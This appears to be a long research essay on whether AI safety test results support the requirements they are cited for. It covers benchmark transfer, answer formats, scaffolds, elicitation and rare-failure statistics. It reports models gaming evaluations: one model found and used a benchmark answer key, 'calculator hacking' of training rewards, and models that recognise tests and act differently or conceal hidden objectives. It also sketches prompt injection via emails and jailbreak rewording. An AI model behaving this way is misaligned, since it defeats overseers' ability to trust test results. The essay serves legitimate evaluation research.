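| Users | Only customers with a valid booking can open a chat | Try an expired booking |
| Data | The software opens only that customer's record | Ask for somebody else's |
| Tools | The assistant can't run code or send email | Inspect the tool list and attempt both |
| Actions | A member of staff approves any refund over €200 | Request €201 |
| Exit | Three off-topic messages transfer the chat to a person | Send three |

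All but the last of these would hold even if the model ignored its instructions. The exit rule depends on a filter to recognise off-topic messages, and the filter can make mistakes too.

Such limits would remove most of what makes a general-purpose agent useful. Hong and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) would include both permission and physical conditions in the domain. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor safely but not be allowed to at certain hours. If it crossed anyway, the earlier safety guarantees would no longer apply.

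A user's intent is much harder to build into a domain than a condition like rain, which a car can detect. A chatbot cannot reliably tell whether a question about mixing cleaning products comes from a worried parent or a poisoner.

### The crash-test argument

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a developer can't restrict how people use a model, good test results can't be assumed to carry over to other situations. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60 km/h, because engineers understand how speed and construction affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of which variables determine a model's answers, so a high safety score doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on requests outside the test, or even on the same requests in different words.

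To show how easily safety scores change, the team took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the introduction. Eleven models produced 35,200 answers, which another model graded. The safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the variants for most of the models, and by as much as 20 points for Mixtral 8x7B.

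The experiment shows that one score from one wording is weak evidence, but not that testing is useless. Evaluators can try 20 wordings and report the worst result, as Stanovsky and colleagues in effect did. For the typical model, only about a quarter of the comparisons between variants were statistically significant. The models were also fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to leading models.

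Even in crash testing, engineers can't assume that a result will hold for a different kind of impact, though they can extrapolate it to a lower speed. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing cars with only a quarter of the front hitting the barrier, and many that had done well in earlier frontal tests did badly.

Some conditions in AI testing can be ordered, as speeds can, so a result under one condition supports claims about others. If skilled testers can't get past a safeguard in 100 attempts, they would also have failed with only ten. If a model can't complete a task with every useful tool and no safeguards, the same model with fewer tools and more safeguards probably can't either. But a request for bomb instructions and a question about medication can't be ordered this way, so safe answers to one don't support a claim about the other.

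### Where results carry over

Scores on different capability tests tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten well-known benchmarks. If a model does well on nine of these, it will probably do well on the tenth. This weakens the crash-test argument for general ability, but a developer still can't tell from these scores how likely a novice is to complete a particular laboratory task.

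OpenAI has evidence that developers can also predict misbehaviour in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with the rates after release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

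The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay was more useful for behaviour that did change, predicting the right direction 84% of the time when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

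So developers can predict much of a model's everyday behaviour without a theory of how it works, as long as they have a representative sample of its use. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, its coding agent, conversations with attached files and all products that other companies build on its models. The results therefore don't show that the method works for any of these.

Safety scores carry over much less well between different kinds of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety tests for agents, and the order of the models was different each time. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it was second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other text, and it recognised only 4% of harmless activity records as harmless. Weak models can do well on the harmful-task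 test because its score counts how much of the task they complete, not whether they refuse. Scores on that test did correlate fairly well with those on a separate jailbreak test (0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge), but both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

How well a benchmark works also depends on the kind of harm it measures. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that they measured concrete harms reasonably well but often failed on harms that depend on norms or context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

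The crash-test argument is therefore too pessimistic about established products with good records of how people use them. It is much stronger for new products, harms that depend on context, and attackers, who can keep rewording a request until it works.

### From the model to the product

Most companies that build products on a model add their own instructions, data, tools and safeguards. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that a product may show the same tendency as the underlying model, but at a different rate from the one measured in the model.

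Suppose a model obeys 5% of the malicious instructions that testers hide in documents (all numbers are invented). One company uses it to summarise its own press releases, which contain no such instructions, so the tendency never shows. Another uses it in an assistant that reads 100,000 incoming emails a day and can send replies. If one email in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, the assistant will obey one about every two days. If staff must approve the replies and catch nine out of ten bad ones, one gets through about every 20 days. These figures assume that the 5% rate holds under the second company's system prompt, which somebody would have to test.

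The product can also create risks that no test of the model covers. Palia and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that correctly summarises the scans it ran but never scanned the most important computers. If evaluators checked only the summary, they would find nothing wrong. When a customer-service agent reports issuing a refund, evaluators have to look at the account to know whether the money moved and whether the customer was entitled to it.

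A company that wants to use a model's test result for a product needs what Palia and colleagues call an evidence transfer argument. It lists what the product shares with the tested system, what has changed, how the changes could affect the result, and which future changes would require a new test. They propose that each record cover one version of a product, one claim and one decision. A record for a hospital's note-taking software might state that version 3.2 wrongly left out the word "not" in fewer than one in 1,000 sentences on English recordings from two clinics. It would also state that the evidence doesn't cover other languages and name the person who accepted that gap.

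The three researchers work at Microsoft and draw on experience rather than an experiment. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such records improve decisions, and that filling in the form could replace thinking.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends testing a product as customers use it, with its memory, filters and tools in place, but in an isolated copy so that tests can't, for example, issue real refunds. It also recommends test tasks that resemble the product's real work, so a medical documentation system should be asked to summarize consultations rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

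To set pass marks, the institute suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the product does otherwise. If one occurs, the developer must fix it and test again. Where no absolute limit makes sense, evaluators can compare the product with its previous version, with people doing the same work or with similar products. Comparison with a previous version has the same weakness as shifting baselines for novices, since several small declines can add up to a large one. The institute acknowledges that results from different settings are hard to compare, so a buyer couldn't easily use them to choose between two products.

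### Ceilings, configurations and shared duties

One reply to the objection about intended use is to set a capability ceiling by specifying an ability that the model must not have in any configuration. If skilled testers can't get a model to help with a dangerous task even with good tools and no safeguards, it matters much less which products people build on it. This is the closest AI evaluation comes to testing a car at top speed. A ceiling also covers users who intend harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

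The ceiling fails if the testers missed a way to bring out the ability, or if somebody later adds it with better tools or further training. It also doesn't prevent harms that require no unusual ability, such as a wrong dose in a patient's record or unfair treatment of job applicants. Some dangerous abilities are also too useful to ban. For example, a model that can find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so many developers would rather sell it with safeguards than keep it below the ceiling.

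Another reply is to write requirements only for named configurations, as Khlaaf's proposal and the records of Palia and colleagues both allow. This makes the requirements much easier to verify, but they don't cover other configurations. A developer that sells access to its model may have thousands of business customers, each with a different system prompt and set of tools, and if it publishes the weights, it can't count the configurations in use.

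Stanovsky and colleagues also start from the application, but they wouldn't rely on benchmark scores. They would require human oversight and audits of real results for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but only warnings to users for lower-risk ones such as summarising text. This would catch failures that laboratory tests miss, but only after some had reached real people. It would also do little about someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack, since that person wouldn't declare the use as high-risk.

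The remaining reply is to divide the duties between the model's developer and the company that builds the product. Mock and colleagues separate the question of whether the model is trustworthy from the question of whether the product does its job correctly. For the hospital's note-taking software, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the model drops or changes words in medical text | Model developer | Test results with the exact version and settings |
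| Give notice before changing or withdrawing that version | Model developer | Dated messages to customers |
| Measure errors in the notes the software actually saves | Product builder | Saved notes compared with recordings |
| Repeat the test after a change of model | Product builder | Results dated before the new version goes live |
| Have a doctor read and sign each note | Hospital | Signatures, and planted errors that doctors should catch |

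Each duty goes to whoever can best carry it out. The developer knows the model, while the builder and the hospital know the patients, the recordings and the consequences of a mistake. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that putting safety duties only on developers of general-purpose models could give a "free pass" to companies that build risky products on them. A builder can't carry out every duty either. Mock and colleagues point out that large developers have so much market power that they may not answer questions about their models unless regulators or customers force them to.

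There could still be work that neither of the two does. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) presents a tool for comparing models' safety in places without a suitable local benchmark, but leaves it to the team deploying the model to show that a score reflects safety there. A small company may not know how to do that. Mock and colleagues also note that products built on general-purpose models are so quick to make that builders may skip quality checks altogether.

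Dividing the duties also assumes there is a product builder. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home is developer, builder and user at once, and has no customer or regulator asking for evidence. An attacker could also split a task between three companies' products so that each request looks harmless. Each company could meet every requirement without seeing the whole plan.

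## Does a test result support the requirement it is cited for?

A product builder can run every test it is responsible for and still not know whether its product meets the requirements, because a score can be correct without supporting the requirement it is cited for. The test may measure something else, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The tested configuration may differ from the one customers get. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

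A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, such as willingness to help attackers. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) adds three qualities that the EU's Code also requires: internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

### Measuring the wrong thing

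Refusal rates are easy to measure, but they don't directly measure harm, which is what matters. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

One reason is that some requests are much more common than others. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and hateful or toxic requests 0.14%. Multiplying the rates gives about one unsafe answer to a self-harm request and seven to hateful or toxic requests per 100,000 requests of all kinds. The failure rates differ about twofold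 in the test, but the expected number of unsafe answers in use differs about sixfold. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test requests, which may not be true.

Many benchmarks also have narrow coverage. Of the 210, 81% tested only risks that researchers had defined in advance, and only 34% specified which risks they left out. A jailbreak test made up of single messages can't support a requirement about attackers who work up to a request over a long conversation.

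A small change to a test can hide an important difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later used a harder version that requires models to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

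Suppose a rule required a developer to add safeguards whenever a new model scored more than 5 points above the last one. Only the second version of the test would have triggered them. The easier version may no longer have been hard enough to distinguish the two models. The sets of questions also differed slightly, so the answer format may not fully explain the different results. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

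*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It then asks them to read some of the questions, explain how these relate to the definition, and check that the test isn't too easy for current models. A test can still be invalid after these steps, but a checker can at least compare the definition with the questions.

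### How the answer format can reverse a pass

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much the form of a question affects the score. Five models answered 220 questions in two forms, once with a list of possible answers and once without. They did this both directly and through a simple scaffold, which produced 4,400 answers. The table gives the share that were safe or correct:

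| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Sycophancy means agreeing with users' opinions to please them. On the sycophancy test and the other two safety tests, the models scored about 5 to 20 points higher without the list of answer options. They scored lower on general knowledge without it, so the open-ended format isn't simply easier.

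A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring, so the models didn't necessarily behave more safely when they wrote their own answers. Either the format or the scoring could change the verdict on a requirement.

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores at least 95% on the bias test (again, an invented threshold). GPT-5.2 would fail the multiple-choice version with 90.0% and pass the open-ended version with 99.2%. Llama 4 Maverick would also fail the first and pass the second, with 94.2% and 97.5%. The other three models would pass both.

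Rankings can also change with the test format. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models at resisting sycophancy, with 57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus was the best, with 75% against 60% for GPT-5.2. A buyer who wanted the less sycophantic model would choose differently depending on which test they saw.

Writing the test format and scoring method into the requirement stops a developer from choosing whichever version gives the better result afterwards. The right format depends on how people will use the model. Open-ended questions are closer to what people type into a chatbot, while multiple choice is closer to software that uses a model to choose between "approve", "reject" and "refer". A model that will be used in both ways should pass the test in both formats.

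Scoring methods need checking too. In the wider study, detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also found, by reading the answers next to their scores, that a programming error had produced a false gap of 48 points.

The format experiment used only 30 to 70 questions for each safety test, and the models date from February 2026. The shifts could be larger or smaller for other models, so a developer would need to measure them on its own models.

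### The tested setup and the released one

Most safety benchmarks send each question straight to the model, but many products put a scaffold around the model. Gringras's main study tested what difference the scaffold makes. It covered the five models from the format experiment (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its four benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The study produced 60,112 scored answers.

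| Setup | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one step | 75.9% |
| Reason and act | The model works in a loop and can use simple tools such as a calculator | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Split and merge | The model divides the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

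The reason-and-act and critic scaffolds made little difference on average. Splitting and merging lowered the score by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Part of this loss occurred because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it divided a multiple-choice question. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

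The effect of a scaffold varies widely between models. On the sycophancy test, splitting and merging lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't use the average effect to predict how a scaffold will change its own model's score.

A score on one part of a benchmark can also hide a decline on another. Some questions in the bias test can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response is to say so. The critic raised the score on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered the score on questions the passage did answer from 84.9% to 67.9%. If a requirement covered only the unanswerable questions, the result would show an improvement even though the assistant had become much worse at answering the rest.

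These were basic scaffolds, not commercial products, and none of the benchmarks measured help with weapons or hacking. Opus 4.6 also built most of the study's software, which could have favoured that model. With Opus excluded, the drop from splitting and merging was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

A customer can get a different setup even without a scaffold. The Network warns that companies hosting a model may run a compressed version or configure it wrongly, which can change its behaviour in ways an average score doesn't show. It recommends a small trial run first to check whether the scores roughly match published ones.

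### Did the evaluators try hard enough?

If the requirement is that a model can't do something, poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. An unclear prompt, a missing tool or too little time to reason can all make a capable model fail. If the requirement is that the model does something reliably, too much elicitation can make it look more reliable than it will be in use. A hospital needs to know how a model performs with prompts its own staff would write, not with one that experts spent a month refining.

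The Network treats elicitation as an experiment. Evaluators begin with two to five questions to see how the model responds. They then use the tuning questions to adjust prompts and settings. For each change, they record what they did, why, and how it affected the result.

With that record, a checker can judge whether the evaluators stopped too early. Suppose a model must complete fewer than 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, and two teams test it over four rounds of elicitation (all numbers are invented):

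| Round | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |

Both teams report 34%, but only Team A has good evidence for a pass. Team A's last round added one point, while Team B's added eight, so a fifth round could easily take Team B past 40%. The requirement could include a stopping rule, for example that the last two rounds together add no more than 3 points.

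Team A might still have missed a completely different approach that works much better. A second team that starts from scratch would be a better check than more rounds by the same people. Neither check is enough if the model deliberately underperforms, which it has more opportunity to do if it detects that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used the answer key to a benchmark meant to test web research. The model had first flagged the questions as unusually specific, then worked out which benchmark they came from. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one example of how test recognition can undermine a result.

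Models don't always mention it when they recognize that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test. But when Anthropic translated models' internal activity into text, it found signs of test recognition in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive actions, and less than 1% of real conversations. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much recognition goes unmentioned.

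A model's recognition that it is being tested makes a result wrong only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence that it does. They trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, which reduced such behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they added such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

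Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap between tested and deployed behaviour like this:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

The differential is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus the rate of the same behaviour in realistic cases, measured on the same tasks. In the paper's example, a model schemes (pursues its own aims covertly) in 5% of tests and 25% of realistic cases, so the differential is −20 percentage points. If the requirement allows a rate of at most 10%, the model passes in testing but breaks the requirement in use.

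Evaluators can't find the differential from an average over test-like and realistic cases. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test-like case and no realistic case, while another behaves safely half the time in both. With equal numbers of each kind of case, both models score 50%, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

If nobody knows the differential, some claims remain valid and others don't:

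| Type of claim | Example | Status when the differential is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | "It broke into a test network" | Valid for the conditions tested |
| How often it does something | "It deceives users in 5% of cases" | Valid for the test, but not an estimate for real use |
| It stays within a limit | "It deceives users in at most 10% of cases" | Unsupported for real use until someone makes a realistic comparison |

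Evaluators can sometimes support a claim that a behaviour stays below a required limit by knowing only whether it is more or less common in the test than in use. If they have good evidence that the test makes the behaviour more common, the test result is an upper bound on how often it would occur in use. They can't simply assume this for deception, because a model whose behaviour is aimed at passing the test may hide it.

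To estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues would build a realistic version of the test and ask independent people whether they can tell it from the original. Evaluators would then run the same tasks in both versions and remove suspected clues one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. The procedure is reasonable, but the realistic version is still a test, and a model may notice details that people miss. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no everyday equivalent. The replayed ChatGPT conversations in Williams and colleagues' study are closer to ordinary use because the messages are real, but they can't supply realistic cases of behaviour that ordinary chats rarely provoke, such as an attack on a computer system.

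Evaluators could also tell the model that a test is real. Suppose a model attacks a computer system in a hacking test, and the evaluators replay the scenario with a message saying that the target belongs to a real, unrelated person. If the model attacks just as often, it is less likely to have attacked only because it thought the target was part of an exercise. But the model may not have believed the message, so the replay can't rule out that explanation.

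If a newer model attacks less often in the same replay but mentions more often that it is being tested, it may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' standard, the evaluators could report that it attacked less often in this scenario, but not that it would attack less often in real use.

### Can a behavioural test show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that some requirements can't be verified by any behavioural test, however realistic. Their main example is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but conceals. A model that conceals its goal in every test produces the same results as a model with no such goal, so the results can't show which one the developer has. They accept that behavioural tests can measure bias and show that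 a model has a certain ability. For claims that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, they also want evidence from inside the model.

Their reasoning is correct for a model that never reveals its hidden objective in testing. But most models with hidden objectives might not be so careful, and in that case tests that find nothing are some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in one test out of 1,000 on average. After 3,000 tests without a sign of it, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

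Now suppose half of all models with hidden objectives recognise every test and never reveal those objectives in one. The same 3,000 clean tests lower the chance only to about 5.5%, and further tests cannot bring it below about 5.3%. The numbers are invented, but a floor like this exists whenever some models can hide their objectives perfectly. Evaluators can't find out how high it is by running more of the same tests.

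The claim in the title that governance "now demands" such proof is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and judged how much access to a model each one implicitly requires. They checked only four against the original legal text and acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on judgement. One provision they cite, from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, requires people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly, but it doesn't mention hidden objectives. The EU's Code calls for developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model and decide whether it is acceptable, which is less than proving that no hidden objective exists.

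Developers can make the mistake that Seth and Sankarapu describe even if no law forces them to. A company that calls the risk acceptable because its tests found no deception is treating that result as proof that the model does not deceive.

Seth and Sankarapu's proposal draws some of its evidence from probes, simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They suggest a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier reproduces such results without being able to copy the model. The verifier would also repeat experiments that switch off parts of the model, and compare the model before and after safety training. Pass marks would be set in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the developer failed.

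Probes also have a validity problem. Researchers need known examples of deception to build and test a probe, and they usually create these examples themselves. A hidden objective that nobody expected might look different inside the model. Even an honest model would set off the probe on about 1 in 100 answers, so someone would have to separate the false alarms from real deception. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a reproducible probe result is not proof, and that the full set of methods isn't yet practical for the largest models. If the pilot failed, they would rather narrow the claims that developers have to prove than accept weak evidence.

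Developers can often replace the absence claim with one they can test. For example, they could require that monitoring catch at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts, rather than that the model have no hidden objective. Two checkers could agree on the result, though the model might still find a kind of sabotage that nobody planted. Seth and Sankarapu argue that limiting what a model can get away with is different from knowing what it is trying to do. They are right, so a developer with evidence of good monitoring should claim only that its monitoring is good.

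### What belongs in the evidence record

A checker who sees only the final score can't detect most of these problems. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. Several organisations have since published guidance, but it is voluntary and covers some kinds of test much better than others.

NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST took comments on the first public draft until March 2026, and the Network's guide still linked to that draft in July. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and on an earlier list of points the Network's members agreed on, which NIST announced in February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The guide is mainly about what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, propensities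 and how much a model helps people, and refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to agents.

RAND's suggestions include studies of how much a model helps people. They cover an evaluation's design, implementation, execution and documentation, so evaluators can start the record before they have results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria assess how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet all of them by fully describing a poor test.

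Taken together, these documents and Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal suggest a record like this:

| What the checker needs to know | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Whether the test fits the requirement | The claim it supports, a sample question and answer, and the result that would have counted against the claim |
| Whether the scoring is sound | The grader's instructions and how often it agreed with people |
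| Whether elicitation was strong enough | Every prompt, tool and setting tried, with the resulting scores |
| Whether the setup matches the release | The version, scaffold and safeguards in the test, next to those customers will get |
| Whether the model recognised the test | How often it mentioned being tested, and a realistic comparison or the reason there isn't one |
| Whether the model cheated | Full transcripts, and the methods used to search them |
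| What the score means | The margin of error and the scores of human experts on the same test |

A record of which result would count against the claim is especially useful if the developer writes it before testing, because afterward the developer can explain away almost any score. STREAM also covers how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. If the record showed two hours between the last test and the decision to release, a checker would know that the developer had little time to interpret the results.

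Some of this can't be public, because a full account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. It also recommends keeping a large share of the questions private. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement about them.

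### What three developers' reports left out

Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with STREAM's 28 criteria. They chose these reports partly because few others available were as detailed. At most 23 of the criteria can apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders.

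Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the reports, and 8 of those were fully met. The reporting on any single test met fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for a test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each report included details that the others lacked, so all three companies could improve their reporting by copying one another.

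None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of the results that would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how it would combine them into a verdict. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort in testing it.

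Missing comparisons can also make a result look less serious. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and that comparison showed some improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead of them on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. For one test, the experts took a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

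The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. All three researchers had helped write the standard. To reduce the effect of their own opinions, two of them scored most of the tests separately before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so the results may not describe current reports.

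Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of simple facts or the planning and reasoning an attacker would need. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would have made this much clearer.

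## How much can testing say about rare and severe harm?

A test can measure the right thing in the right configuration, with a complete record, and still be too small to detect rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of missing it. With millions of users, the failure will occur soon after release. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the highest failure rate the test could not rule out.

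### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so:

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The ISO 21448 formula for failure-free test driving is the same calculation.

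After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

The calculation also assumes perfect grading. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results support a limit of only 0.2%.

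### Thirty templates are not 3,000 trials

Evaluators often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so each extra variant adds little information. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 templates with 100 variants each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.5. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

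design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5

Dividing 3,000 by 50.5 leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

That figure is approximate. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect describes how correlation affects the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With these numbers, that model gives a limit of about 1.9%. The two methods differ by more than a factor of two, but even the lower figure is 19 times the limit for independent trials.

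A run with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the developer has to take the correlation from an earlier run that had some, or assume a cautious value. Writing more templates helps much more than adding variants. With 300 templates and ten variants each, the same 3,000 trials would count as about 545 independent ones, for a limit of 0.55%.

Developers rarely publish enough data to make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers, but the card didn't include the number of harmful ones. Readers could estimate the share of risky prompts (0.33% to 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of harmful answers, which is what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found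 only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports described the correlation.

### 275 million miles

Makers of self-driving cars also have trouble using tests to measure rare and severe harm. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

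That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

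AI developers can test quickly by running thousands of conversations at once. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in their study of simulated deployment. But they warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

AI developers are worse off in other respects. A developer may replace its model within months and can't simply add the old model's failure-free trials to the new one's. Many AI harms also lack a human benchmark like drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so it isn't clear how many trials would be enough.

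### What a clean red-team result supports

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Kaur argues that critics are wrong to dismiss such tests as nearly worthless, and that developers should instead work out which claims a given test can support. There are three conditions, each of which extends what a clean result can show:

| Condition | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
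| Statistical sufficiency | Enough independent trials | A limit on the failure rate for requests like those in the test |
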